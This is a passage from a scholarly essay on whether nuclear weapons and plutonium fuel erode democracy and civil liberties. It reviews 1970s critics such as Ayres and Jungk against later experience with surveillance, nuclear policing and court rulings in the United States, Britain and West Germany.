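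DeVolpi and three other physicists, all of whom had helped the defence, argue that secrecy and democracy are fundamentally at odds. They thought that any competent research group could have worked out Morland's ideas, and that building a bomb from his article would still take a large, advanced country and billions of dollars. But one of them had worried that publication might encourage a country to try. Both views can be right, since secrecy may delay a new bomb programme without preventing it.

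Atomic secrecy did restrict the press in this case, as Winner feared, but the case doesn't show that the bomb required such a broad rule. Congress could have applied the ordinary rule for military secrets, which would have made officials identify what was dangerous. The magazine's editors also criticised the government openly throughout, and the government could not prevent their legal defence.

### Does the bomb make democracy impossible?

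In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the American political theorist Robert Dahl argued more broadly that citizens had in effect handed the gravest decisions to a small group of officials and experts, whom he compared to the guardians who rule Plato's ideal state. He thought this group had no special claim to decide, because technical knowledge doesn't make anyone a better judge of which risks or how many deaths are acceptable.

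The decision to build the hydrogen bomb fits Dahl's description. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against it, but their report stayed secret until 1974, and secrecy kept the public out of the decision. DeVolpi and colleagues believe that a public debate might well have delayed the weapon. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and frightened voters might have demanded the hydrogen bomb.

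In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. A conventional war needs the consent of many people, since the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and soldiers and their families must be willing to take part. A president can launch nuclear weapons without the consent of any of these people. Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen in 1973 that he could go into his office and pick up the telephone, and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead.

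Wellerstein names Scarry and Winner among critics who treat sole command as an inherent property of the technology, and argues that nuclear history doesn't support this view. Reformers have proposed many alternatives to sole command that would keep the bomb. One would require the vice-president and the speaker of the House to consent to any launch, unless nobody could reach them in time. A 2017 bill would have required Congress to declare war before a first strike. A crisis might get worse while Congress debated, and its members have often been more warlike than the president. But the strongest argument for sole command depends on there being no time to consult, and a country considering a first strike often has time.

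Scarry is right that one person can start a nuclear war without the consent of the people who would die in it. Voters elect that person, but elections are no remedy after a launch. This loss of control is limited to one enormous decision and hasn't turned the rest of the government into a dictatorship. The United States, Britain and France have held competitive elections throughout their decades as nuclear powers.

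### Who should decide in an emergency?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that managerial hierarchy served elites, also doubted that it could make some technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* he described systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody has foreseen, so the people nearest the trouble need the freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so fast that staff must carry out prepared instructions at once, which requires central control. Perrow thought an organisation could not combine that freedom with central control well, so serious accidents in such systems were bound to happen eventually. He put nuclear weapons and nuclear power in this class and wanted to abandon both.

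If Perrow is right, Winner's chain of command is necessary but not enough to keep the bomb safe. Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts found an apparent exception to the dilemma on American aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. For most of the day, decisions followed rank. During intense flying, they passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing by reporting that the deck was unsafe. Authority returned to the usual ranks when the pressure eased.

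The carrier studies show that strict hierarchy and local judgment can coexist in one crew. It's less clear how far this applies to nuclear weapons. Carrier crews learn from many real landings, but missile crews can only rehearse a launch. Wrongly cancelling a landing also does little harm, because the pilot can go round again. That makes it safe to let a junior sailor stop a landing, but it doesn't justify giving anyone the power to start a war.

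Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety*. He found a long series of near-accidents, some caused partly by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The wrong bell rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer on the spot corrected the warning system's error by driving onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better than the optimists. No American weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident, but the absence of a rare event is weak evidence of safety.

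Every nuclear state is believed to reserve the decision to begin a nuclear war for a few people at the top, at least in peacetime. This part of Winner's claim looks like a strict requirement, because if hundreds of officers could each decide for themselves, one officer's bad judgment could start a war. But the power to refuse can be shared with a second minister, a second officer or a committee. Sharing it makes a wrongful launch less likely, though it also makes launching somewhat slower and less certain. A rigid hierarchy in which everyone obeys would therefore be less safe than the arrangements nuclear states already have.

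## Why did critics in the 1970s think plutonium would end civil liberties?

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear energy, proposed letting electricity companies burn plutonium in ordinary reactors. Commercial plants would then separate, store and ship a material that can fuel a bomb. The military holds nuclear weapons and a few officials control their use, but critics feared that protecting commercial plutonium would mean watching many people who had nothing to do with weapons.

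### Two thousand reactors

These fears rested on forecasts of a very large nuclear industry. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a 1977 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, looked back at these forecasts. The United States was expected to have 2,000 reactors by 2020, some 60 plants reprocessing plutonium or making it into fuel, and more than a million plutonium workers.

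Until then, American companies had left the plutonium in their used fuel, where radioactive waste protected it from thieves, or sent it to the military or into storage. In *Policing Plutonium*, Ayres (1975) argued that recycling would give thieves new chances to steal it during shipment from storage to the fuel plants, processing there, shipment as finished fuel, and storage at each reactor. Ayres thought that lack of plutonium was the only remaining obstacle to a privately made bomb, since the methods were public and shops sold everything else.

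*Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* (1974), a book by Mason Willrich and Theodore Taylor, brought the danger to wide attention. John Barton, a law professor at Stanford, studied the civil liberties question for the government in 1975. He later recalled in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* that the book had led to great interest in tighter protection.

Bookkeeping could not solve the problem because, as Hayes also argued, large plants lose track of some material. The AEC's limit for unaccounted-for plutonium was 0.5 percent. Ayres pointed out that a careful employee could take enough for a bomb, a little at a time, before the accounts showed any missing.

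In 1974, consultants to the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote the Rosenbaum Report, which advised plants to prepare for an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders. It also recommended that intelligence agencies infiltrate groups that might try to steal plutonium. A lawyer and two scientists quoted this advice as a warning in *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties? We can't have both* (Speth, Tamplin and Cochran, 1974).

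They also argued that recycling would save very little money. It would cut the fuel cost of a nuclear plant by up to 15 percent, fuel made up less than 20 percent of the cost of nuclear power, and nuclear power would supply about 15 percent of the country's energy in 1985:

0.15 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.0045

That saving is less than half of one percent of the energy bill, partly because the bill includes all the oil, gas and coal that Americans burned. For a company that sold nuclear electricity, the saving could be as much as 3 percent of its costs.

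Nobody had yet tried to steal plutonium for a bomb, as far as the Office of Technology Assessment could tell. Officials had recorded 288 threats or violent incidents against American nuclear sites and offices between 1969 and 1975, 240 of them bomb threats. None had killed or injured anyone. But very little separated plutonium was then in commercial use, so this record was weak evidence about an industry that might ship more than a thousand tonnes a year by 2000.

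### Ayres's argument, measure by measure

Ayres acknowledged that the private nuclear industry had protected its materials for two decades without seriously threatening civil liberties. He argued that plutonium recycling would change this, because a single theft could do more harm than any crime the law had dealt with. Most of his article is about what American courts would then allow.

Ayres began with the workers. In 1974 Congress authorised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to restrict plutonium jobs to people whose "character, associations, and loyalty" it had investigated. Congress had used similar wording in 1946 for people with access to atomic secrets. Ayres expected the AEC to copy the rules for military nuclear weapons, and feared that employers would treat debts, sexual conduct or opposition to nuclear policy as signs of unreliability. At Kerr-McGee's plant in Oklahoma, managers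 had already made workers take lie-detector tests, with questions about affairs with colleagues, union membership and conversations with newspaper reporters. They demoted workers who refused. The union question shows how easily a company could use security to gain power over its own staff.

To detect plots outside the plants, the government would want informers and wiretaps. Ayres found that the Supreme Court allowed almost unlimited use of informers. A 1968 law required a judge's warrant for most wiretaps, but judges had refused none of the 816 applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. The government could also try to justify a warrantless wiretap by claiming that it was protecting the country from foreign powers. One court had accepted this argument for a tap on the Jewish Defense League in New York, because the group's activities had led the Soviet government to threaten Americans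 living in Moscow.

If plutonium were stolen, police would have to enter buildings to look for it, because it gives off so little penetrating radiation that, when well wrapped, it is about as hard to detect as gold or heroin. The US Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched. But in *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the Supreme Court had weighed the need to search against the intrusion on residents and allowed building inspectors to get warrants for whole areas. Ayres concluded that the same test would let police search an entire neighbourhood for plutonium.

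Ayres expected still harsher measures if the thief claimed to have built a bomb. Troops might impose a curfew, detain people who got in the way and try them in military courts. The Supreme Court had ruled after the Civil War that the army could not try civilians while the ordinary courts were open, but Ayres doubted that judges would enforce this with a city at risk. He thought brutal interrogations were inevitable if the government had only a few hours. He wrote that such measures would "approach the establishment of tyranny", though he hoped they would be temporary.

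Ayres's argument rests on weighing risk against intrusion. If a programme of wiretaps lowered the yearly chance of a bomb that would kill 50,000 people by 1 in 10,000, it would save five lives a year on average, and many judges would think that worth some tapped telephones. The same reasoning would support the next measure, even if it added only a little safety. Ayres didn't think the measures would work very well. He pointed out that a determined infiltrator would take care to look innocent, and that probably no system could prevent every theft. His claim is about what frightened officials and judges would accept, so it could be true even if surveillance did little to protect plutonium.

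Ayres also expected the pressure to grow over time and as the quantity of plutonium increased. He warned that courts and legislatures might eventually give up their checks on the executive, and that an authoritarian "nuclear priesthood" might replace ordinary law enforcement. He therefore wanted the country to decide before recycling began, while the danger was still hypothetical. He argued that a 1969 environmental law already required the AEC to publish an assessment of the effects on civil liberties, though he admitted that this was a novel reading of the law.

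Ayres wrote that this assessment should consider ways of protecting plutonium that cost more but threaten liberty less. Companies could mix it with highly radioactive material, a method called spiking, or build their plants together in "nuclear parks". Both methods serve the same purpose as surveillance, and Ayres's willingness to consider them weakens any strict reading of his thesis. He had a good case that the AEC's plan would endanger civil liberties, but he did not show that every way of recycling plutonium would.

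### Weinberg's priesthood and Jungk's nuclear state

One of the critics' most useful quotations came from a supporter of nuclear power, Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He wrote that nuclear engineers had made "a Faustian bargain with society", offering an inexhaustible source of energy and demanding in return unusual vigilance and unusually long-lived institutions. He compared this with the "military priesthood" that guarded nuclear weapons, and thought that peaceful nuclear energy would probably require something similar, perhaps for longer.

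Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. In an unpublished 1973 paper quoted by Speth and colleagues, Weinberg observed that no government had lasted a thousand years and that only the Catholic Church had survived for two thousand. He suggested that an international authority, modeled on the Church, set doctrine and hold together experts working in their own countries.

Weinberg wanted expertise that would outlast governments. This does not require a police state. The Catholic Church, for example, has kept its organisation going under many kinds of government. Ayres, by contrast, used "priesthood" to mean a central authority strong enough to enforce strict safeguards. A country could have Weinberg's experts without Ayres's authority. Speth and colleagues doubted that it could have even the experts. They pointed out that a tank at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State, had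 leaked 115,000 gallons of radioactive waste over 51 days while nobody was monitoring it.

In West Germany, the writer Robert Jungk coined the term "nuclear state" (*Atomstaat*) for what critics feared. He first used it at a rally against the planned Brokdorf reactor in February 1977, days before news broke that the secret service had illegally bugged Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager. Jungk published a book under that title the same year. The Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy* summarises it chapter by chapter.

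Much of Jungk's evidence came from people in the industry. Workers at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, who called themselves "radiation fodder", told him about their conditions. He concluded that they sacrificed their freedom of speech as well as their health. He predicted that the industry would examine its employees' politics and any sign of an unstable character, "or even an unorthodox life-style". He also expected governments to link public and private data banks into a single system for watching citizens. He thought security would become a permanent feature of politics once the number of nuclear installations had "passed a certain stage".

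Jungk gave no number, which makes that prediction hard to test. He also gave two reasons for linking the data banks, terrorism and fear about nuclear installations. West Germany was then facing the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, so even without reactors it had a motive to collect files on its citizens. If its police linked their files, as Jungk predicted, plutonium might have had little to do with it, which is an example of Elster's problem of the third factor.

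### Official bodies took the danger seriously

Barton wrote his 1975 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work. According to his later summary, he concluded that the most serious threat to civil liberties was the general surveillance that might accompany plutonium recycling. He was less worried about crises, the subject of the second half of Ayres's argument. He was undecided whether Congress should pass a law in advance to limit what the government could do in a nuclear emergency, because such a law might also encourage officials to use exceptional powers.

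Three lawyers, Timothy Dyk, Daniel Marcus and William Kolasky, wrote another report for the NRC that year. They proposed that the NRC choose the least restrictive safeguard that would solve a given problem. They said the NRC should consider how deeply and how often each measure intruded, how many people it affected, whether those people worked in the industry, and whether the same intrusion would happen anyway.

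By 1977 the forecasts were smaller. The Office of Technology Assessment used an official estimate of 507 reactors in 2000, with at most 20,000 fuel-cycle workers needing security clearances, 13,000 of whom would have their backgrounds closely investigated. The earlier forecast of a million plutonium workers was for 2020, so the two are not directly comparable. The Office also noted that companies could avoid transporting pure plutonium by building the plants side by side, or by mixing the plutonium with uranium before it left the reprocessing plant.

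The Office found some common ground among critics and supporters. Both accepted that recycling would need strict security, that no government could remove every motive for theft, and that technology alone would not be enough. They disagreed about whether the necessary security was compatible with a free society, and the Office described three views:

- Opponents of recycling held that only a programme with almost no risk would satisfy the public, and that the courts would allow whatever it required. Any limits in the original law would disappear after the first serious incident.
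- The industry's supporters answered that military and commercial operators had managed safeguards for decades. Workers could choose other jobs, and a strong society should not let a few terrorists deny it energy.
- A middle group thought that safeguards and freedom could coexist if Americans openly accepted a small permanent risk of theft. The government would have to reject some effective measures because they cost too much liberty, and keep rejecting them after an incident.

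The Office saw weaknesses in each view. Opponents feared surveillance of the public, but there might be little need for it if companies built their plants side by side and defended them well. Supporters could not prove that nobody had already stolen plutonium, since plants had failed to account for significant amounts over twenty years. Workers might also have few other jobs to choose from in a small town where a plutonium plant was the main employer. The Office doubted that the middle group's moderate rules would survive a successful theft and a frightened public.

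The dispute was mainly about how much risk of theft Americans would accept, as the middle group's position shows most clearly. The Office concluded that neither logic nor empirical investigation could settle the dispute, because each view rested on a judgment about how Americans would react to danger. That conclusion was reasonable in 1977, when nobody could observe how a plutonium industry affected a free country over several decades.

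In Britain, a royal commission under the physicist Sir Brian Flowers examined the same issue in 1976. In *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, Flowers (1976) recommended that the government give major consideration to the "unquantifiable effects" of security measures when deciding on substantial nuclear development, and that it not commit to a large programme until the public had understood and weighed the issues. According to *Nuclear Power and Civil Liberties*, a later book chapter, the commission called the effect on civil liberties "a central issue" in the debate.

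But the commission did not ask Britain to give up nuclear power. In May 1977 Peter Shore, the environment secretary, told Parliament that it had found abandoning fission "neither wise nor justified" (Hansard, 1977). Tony Benn, the energy secretary, had already answered a question about the report by saying that the government took strict measures to protect plutonium and that the commission had recognised their effectiveness (Hansard, 1976). Benn's answer didn't address the commission's worry, since effective measures could also be intrusive.

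Benn was less reassuring in private. Paul Sieghart and Lewis Hawser visited him for JUSTICE, the British section of the International Commission of Jurists, and asked whether the dangers to civil liberties were "merely fanciful". JUSTICE told its members that the dangers turned out to be "nothing of the kind". Sieghart then wrote to *The Times*, which published his letter on 31 March 1977. JUSTICE also claimed that President Carter had reversed American policy on plutonium partly because of the risks to civil liberties.

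JUSTICE presented its concerns to the Windscale Inquiry, where a High Court judge considered a proposal to reprocess British and foreign nuclear fuel in north-west England. JUSTICE's *Plutonium and liberty* (1978), which drew on this evidence, had the cautious subtitle "some possible consequences of nuclear reprocessing for an open society". The judge recommended that the plant go ahead. *Nuclear energy and independence*, an account sympathetic to the objectors, complained that he had rejected all their arguments.

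### Replies at New York University

By the time New York University held a symposium on nuclear power and civil liberties in 1980–81, the American industry was cancelling reactors. The editors still wrote in *The Setting* that the industry's emphasis on security was "inherently hostile" to the American tradition of civil liberties, though several speakers disagreed.

Gerald Charnoff, a lawyer who had worked for about twenty electricity companies, saw only a series of "what ifs". He quoted Ayres's concession about the industry's first two decades and said there had been isolated abuses since, but no pattern. The NRC had recently considered government-style loyalty clearances for reactor staff. The companies objected, and the NRC settled for reliability checks that did not cover beliefs or sexual practices.

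This shows that a regulator could choose a milder measure when one was available. But the stricter investigations applied to employees of fuel manufacturers, some of which handled material that could go into a bomb. Ayres had predicted strict vetting for people with access to plutonium, so his argument is also consistent with Charnoff's example.

Peter Bradford, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, pointed out that other energy sources had harmed liberty too, citing slavery and the violence against union organisers in the coalfields. When he was a utility regulator in Maine, a bombing at an electricity company and a threat against the regulators had led him and his colleagues to move their hearings to an armory and require visitors to give their names. That dispute was over electricity prices, not nuclear power. But Bradford thought that if the United States adopted plutonium fuel,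 the problems for civil liberties would increase "by several orders of magnitude". He would "differentiate nuclear power with plutonium very sharply from nuclear power without it".

Two other panellists in *Response*, Alletta Belin and Renee Parsons, were more worried about current practice. Belin said that electricity companies freely admitted photographing their opponents and collecting public information about them. The companies did this without a plutonium economy, which suggests that they had their own reasons to watch critics. Parsons feared that a proposal to reprocess commercial fuel for weapons would extend national defence secrecy to the whole industry.

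By then Barton had become more optimistic. The United States was unlikely to recycle much plutonium, and the federal guard force the AEC had once proposed didn't exist. Private guards protected the plants, and the rules let them shoot only to defend themselves or others. He also found some evidence in the public reaction to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when Americans blamed the government and did not ask it to take more power.

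Barton admitted that one accident was weak evidence. It involved neither a theft nor an enemy, and he thought the public would react differently to foreign terrorists. John Shattuck, replying to Barton from the perspective of the American Civil Liberties Union, worried more about the years before an emergency. In *Response*, he argued that clearances and surveillance meant to prevent a disaster could have longer-lasting effects than the actions taken after one. Some clearance rules excluded gay people and people with close relatives in hostile countries. He said the public might, over time, accept major losses of liberty because it wanted safety more.

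### What the critics predicted

Most of the critics' predictions depended on commercial plutonium, and some on a theft. In Britain, Grove-White (1980) listed similar predictions in *Human rights and nuclear power*, but expected major infringements from greater reliance on nuclear power in general, "particularly" if the plutonium fuel cycle came into wide use.

| Prediction | Condition | Who made it | What would count against it |
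|---|---|---|---|
| Employers or the state investigate workers' politics, associations and private lives | Workers have access to commercial plutonium | Ayres, Speth and colleagues, Jungk | A plutonium industry that runs for years with checks on reliability only |
| Agents infiltrate and tap suspected groups, and may also watch peaceful opponents | Large amounts of plutonium are in commercial use | Ayres, Grove-White | No more surveillance than in similar countries without the industry |
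| Police search whole districts, and the government may detain people or impose martial law | Someone steals plutonium or makes a credible threat | Ayres | A real theft that police handle with ordinary warrants |
| Courts and legislatures loosen their control as time passes | The stock of plutonium grows | Ayres | Stocks grow for decades while legal limits hold or become stricter |
| Only a totalitarian state may be able to run the system safely | Reactors are the main source of energy | Hayes | A free country that relies mainly on reactors and runs them safely |

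A country that never separates plutonium is not evidence against Ayres's prediction, however free it remains, and the police response to a theft can be observed only where one has happened. Ayres set no date by which the courts should have given way, but he expected the pressure to increase with the stock of plutonium, which governments can measure.

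## What happened to civil liberties in the democracies that built nuclear power?

The democracies at the centre of the 1970s argument made different choices about plutonium. The United States gave up commercial reprocessing. West Germany planned a breeder reactor and a large reprocessing plant but never ran either. Britain reprocessed fuel for decades and stored most of the plutonium. France still reprocesses its fuel and burns the plutonium in ordinary reactors.

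### The United States gives up plutonium fuel

In 1976 President Gerald Ford decided that the United States should not recycle plutonium unless there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. He put preventing proliferation above economic interests, according to a policy summary at the Ford Library Museum. On 7 April 1977 his successor, Jimmy Carter, went further. He deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money to complete a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*.

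In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's copy of his statement, Carter based the decision on the danger of proliferation and on "strong scientific and economic evidence". He added that the country could sustain a viable nuclear industry without reprocessing. JUSTICE believed that civil liberties had also influenced him, but he did not list them among his reasons.

Ronald Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not return. Clements (2024), in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, blames financial and technical obstacles. He runs a group that campaigns against plutonium fuel, but people who favour recycling give similar reasons. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment*, an article on a 2026 study that recommends recycling, lists low uranium prices, fear of proliferation and unstable government policy as the reasons the industry never took off. One of the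 study's three writers works for Oklo, a reactor company that wants to recycle fuel.

The United States gave up on the plutonium industry that Ayres's argument assumed, mainly because of foreign policy and cost. The freedoms Americans have kept since 1977 are therefore weak evidence of how such an industry would have affected civil liberties.

American reactors still needed protection, because a saboteur could release radiation without stealing anything. Since the early 1990s their owners have had to check the background and assess the psychology of everyone allowed into sensitive areas without an escort, and have supervisors watch them for unusual behaviour. After the attacks of September 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to strengthen their guard forces, and in 2005 Congress required mock attacks on each plant at least every three years. Jungk had expected the industry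 to look for signs of instability in its workers, and American plants do. But the screening applies to people who choose to work at a plant, and private companies still employ the guards.

### Files on American opponents

Ayres feared that plutonium would lead agents to watch peaceful critics of nuclear power. American police and companies were already doing so when he wrote. *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977), an article in the radical newspaper *Fifth Estate*, collected cases that an activist newsletter had researched.

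In Texas, the state police compiled a dossier on Robert Pomeroy, an airline pilot who led a citizens' group against a planned reactor near Dallas. Other police units had reported that sabotage of power lines might involve people on the fringe of legitimate protest. The dossier quoted an unnamed source who suspected that the group was a front for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. After the dossier came to light in 1974, the state police apologised to Pomeroy and destroyed the file, but refused to say how many other opponents they had investigated.

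In 1972, the electricity company serving Washington, D.C., began keeping an "anti" file of names, newspaper articles and letters to the editor. The Baltimore police watched, photographed and sometimes infiltrated citizens' groups, including opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactor. They also watched black elected officials, clergymen and people protesting against electricity prices.

The Baltimore list suggests that the police were hostile to dissent in general and that opponents of a reactor were one target among many. No plutonium economy existed in the early 1970s, so it cannot have caused any of this. The cases better support the modest claim that police and companies that habitually watch critics will also watch critics of nuclear power.

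A case from Virginia fits Ayres's argument more closely. In January 1975 a state legislator introduced a bill, at the request of the Virginia Electric and Power Company, that would have let the company set up its own police force with only the approval of a city or county judge. Its officers could have arrested people anywhere in the state and read the confidential records open to ordinary police. The company's security chief said it needed these powers to meet the Atomic Energy Commission's security standards. The bill did not pass, but the company had used nuclear danger to justify police power over the general public, as the critics had predicted.

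Karen Silkwood, who worked at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, died in a car crash in 1974 on her way to meet a union official and a reporter. A writer whose book cast Silkwood in a poor light later told a congressional subcommittee that the FBI had shown her nearly 1,000 pages of its documents on the case. The subcommittee's lawyer said congressional investigators had been unable to get them. The writer also said she had given the FBI information about colleagues at her newspaper, including a columnist who criticised nuclear power. This secret practice weakened accountability, and it became public because elected politicians held a hearing.

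### Britain arms its nuclear police

Britain kept reprocessing spent fuel, so it is a better test of how plutonium affects policing. The Atomic Energy Authority had run its own constabulary since 1955, mostly unarmed. In 1976 Tony Benn, the energy secretary, asked Parliament to let its officers carry guns without individual firearms certificates. He said that terrorists might try to seize plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that armed guards already protected the same materials when the military owned them.

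Benn described the limits in detail, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Constables would collect their weapons from an armoury and return them after each shift. They could follow plutonium in transit anywhere, but he expected them to chase thieves across the country only immediately after an attack. The chief constable would answer to the Authority, the Authority to a minister, and the minister to Parliament. Benn left ordinary power stations out of the bill because a thief could do little with their fuel, and said the government had "thought it right to draw a clear line at this stage".

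MPs saw weaknesses in these assurances. Alan Beith told Benn that a law may grant much wider powers than a minister envisages. Gordon Wilson objected that MPs would not see the standing orders that set the rules for using weapons. In a later debate, an MP warned that an armed police authority that dealt with the public without proper accountability could be "a very dangerous threat to our civil liberties" (Hansard, 1976). In December 1977 the Commons debated a motion asking the government not to take any decision leading to a plutonium-based economy "without full regard to the protection of existing civil liberties" (Hansard, *Nuclear Energy*, 1977).

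The line Benn drew did not last. Statewatch's *UK* (2012), a notice from a group that monitors civil liberties, reports that the government extended the constabulary's powers after September 2001 and announced a new force under ministerial control in 2002. The Energy Act 2004 created this force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which now polices reactor sites such as Sizewell, Heysham and Torness as well as Sellafield (formerly Windscale), where Britain keeps its plutonium.

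The 2004 Act reduced the area in which the force's officers held police powers from within 15 miles of the Authority's sites to within 5 kilometres of nuclear sites. But it also gave them powers anywhere in Great Britain for purposes connected with protecting nuclear sites and materials. Senior officers could authorise searches for terrorist articles without grounds for suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against this kind of search in 2010, in a case unrelated to nuclear power, and Parliament replaced the power with a narrower one. Under its present policy, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary needs a specific legal power for each search.

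By 31 March 2026 the force employed over 1,800 officers and staff, according to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Its work had also spread beyond nuclear power. In April 2025 it took over the armed protection of four other energy sites, at St Fergus, Garlogie, Easington and Bacton, and took on more than 100 officers from the Ministry of Defence Police. It provides over 60 percent of the extra armed officers that Britain can call on in an emergency, and it helped to police the state visits of Presidents Macron and Trump. The force's armed officers also spent three months on cross-Channel ferries at the Home Office's request, according to the Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025).

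Hayes predicted a paramilitary nuclear police, and a critic could fairly say that Britain has one. The force began by guarding a few plutonium and research sites and now does general security work, which is the spread from nuclear security into public life that Winner feared. But the four energy sites it took over already had armed police, so the transfer changed which force guards them more than how many guns are there. Terrorism also explains the armed officers on ferries better than plutonium does.

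The force still answers to people outside it. A public body governs it and reports to Parliament, and a minister holds that body to account. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the force's exercises, and the inspectorate for ordinary police forces also inspects the force. Its funding is less reassuring, because most of the money comes from the companies that operate the sites. The governing body describes itself as responsible to those companies as well as accountable to the minister.

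### Secrecy and the Sizewell objectors

Jungk reported that the British government had extended D-notices, its requests to editors not to publish defence information, to civilian nuclear matters. In the 1950s these notices kept the *Daily Express* from reporting defects at Windscale, according to the Robert Jungk Bibliothek. Windscale was then making plutonium for bombs, so the secrecy that came with weapons also covered the safety of workers and people living nearby.

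Three decades later, during a public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, a firm of security consultants used a detective agency to find out objectors' names, addresses and political leanings, according to a press report copied in Powerbase's *Talk:Poland Street*. The consultants would not say who had paid for this, but the likely client, according to the report, was a foreign reactor builder. All the information was available in newspapers or at the inquiry's office.

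An MP also asked whether police at the inquiry were singling out cars with anti-nuclear stickers. The Home Office minister replied that they were checking vehicles for security and paid no particular attention to the stickers (Hansard 1984). Hilda Murrell, who had planned to object to the reactor, was murdered that year. During the murder investigation, Special Branch, the political section of the police, questioned private detectives about their surveillance of protesters, according to a summary in *New Statesman 1985*. Campaigners suspected the security services of killing her, but in 2005 a court convicted a local man who had been 16 at the time of the murder.

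The detectives were collecting information for a private client, and Sizewell's reactor burns uranium. As in Baltimore, the surveillance was real, but the dispute over building a reactor explains it better than the need to protect plutonium does.

### The British plutonium that nobody used

At the end of 2023 Britain held 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium, 24.1 tonnes of it belonging to other countries, according to the IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025), published by an international group of nuclear experts. The US Atomic Energy Commission had allowed plants to lose track of up to 0.5 percent of their plutonium. For the British stock, that share would be:

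140.9 tonnes × 0.005 ≈ 0.7 tonnes

This is about 700 kilograms, or 176 times the 4 kilograms that Hayes gave as a critical mass. It is an illustration based on an American limit, not an estimate of British losses. But it shows why Britain could not rely on bookkeeping and had to put armed guards around the stock.

In 2011 the government preferred to turn the plutonium into mixed oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. No British reactor project uses such fuel, and the plant that made it closed that year, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Plutonium* (2025). In January 2025 the government decided to immobilise the British-owned plutonium and eventually bury it. The minister described the aim as putting the material "beyond reach" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Plutonium Disposition Strategy*, 2025). Storing it requires frequent repackaging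 and armed police, and costs over £70 million a year, according to the BBC's *UK to dispose of radioactive plutonium stockpile*.

Immobilisation means locking the plutonium into a stable, rock-like solid. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Decommissioning underpins ambitions for homegrown clean energy* reports that in December 2025 workers turned the first can of plutonium residue into a form fit for disposal. The Authority is still researching the best method for the rest. A plant to repackage more than 30,000 containers should start work in 2029, according to its *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test*.

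Britain therefore built up a large and growing stock of plutonium, one of the conditions the critics had described, but without the constant traffic in fuel that Ayres expected. Most of the plutonium sat at one site, which is much easier to guard than hundreds of lorries and reactors. Keeping it there served as a substitute for surveillance, although nobody chose it for that reason. Burying the plutonium would remove much of the need for guards, so Weinberg's permanent priesthood may have less to look after than he thought.

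### West Germany: Traube, Kalkar and Brokdorf

The bugging of Klaus Traube is the clearest case of the state spying on someone in the plutonium industry. Traube managed Interatom, the company in charge of the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. He had supported nuclear power until he read *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned that natural resources could run out. The secret service bugged him illegally because it suspected him of passing secrets to terrorist sympathisers.

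Traube's case fits Jungk's prediction well. He worked with plutonium technology, his contacts and opinions made him a suspect, and officials broke the law to bug him. But the case also shows the prediction's limits. West German law had not changed to suit the reactor, since the bugging was illegal, and the press exposed it. Fear of the Red Army Faction was at least as strong a motive as fear for plutonium. The case shows that such spying was possible, but we can't tell from it how common the practice was.

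The Kalkar reactor came before West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1978. A lower court had doubted that officials could license a fast breeder under a general law on nuclear energy, given the possible consequences. The judges upheld the law. They ruled that the basic decision for or against nuclear power belonged to parliament, which had to reconsider it if new dangers appeared, and that citizens must accept the small risk left after every practical precaution. Ayres had feared that frightened judges would hand power to the police, but this court deferred to elected politicians, who later changed their minds. Builders finished the reactor, but it never went into operation.

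At Brokdorf, where Jungk had first spoken of the nuclear state, civil liberties fared better than he expected. In 1981 the local authority banned demonstrations over a wide area around the building site, and tens of thousands of people came anyway. In 1985 the Constitutional Court ruled that freedom of assembly is essential to democracy, and that the authorities could ban a demonstration only as a last resort, when there was an immediate danger to public safety. Failure to register a demonstration in advance was not enough to justify a ban, and peaceful demonstrators kept their rights even if a minority turned violent. The ruling became the foundation of German law on demonstrations. The Brokdorf reactor started up the next year, so the state did not have to suppress protest to run it.

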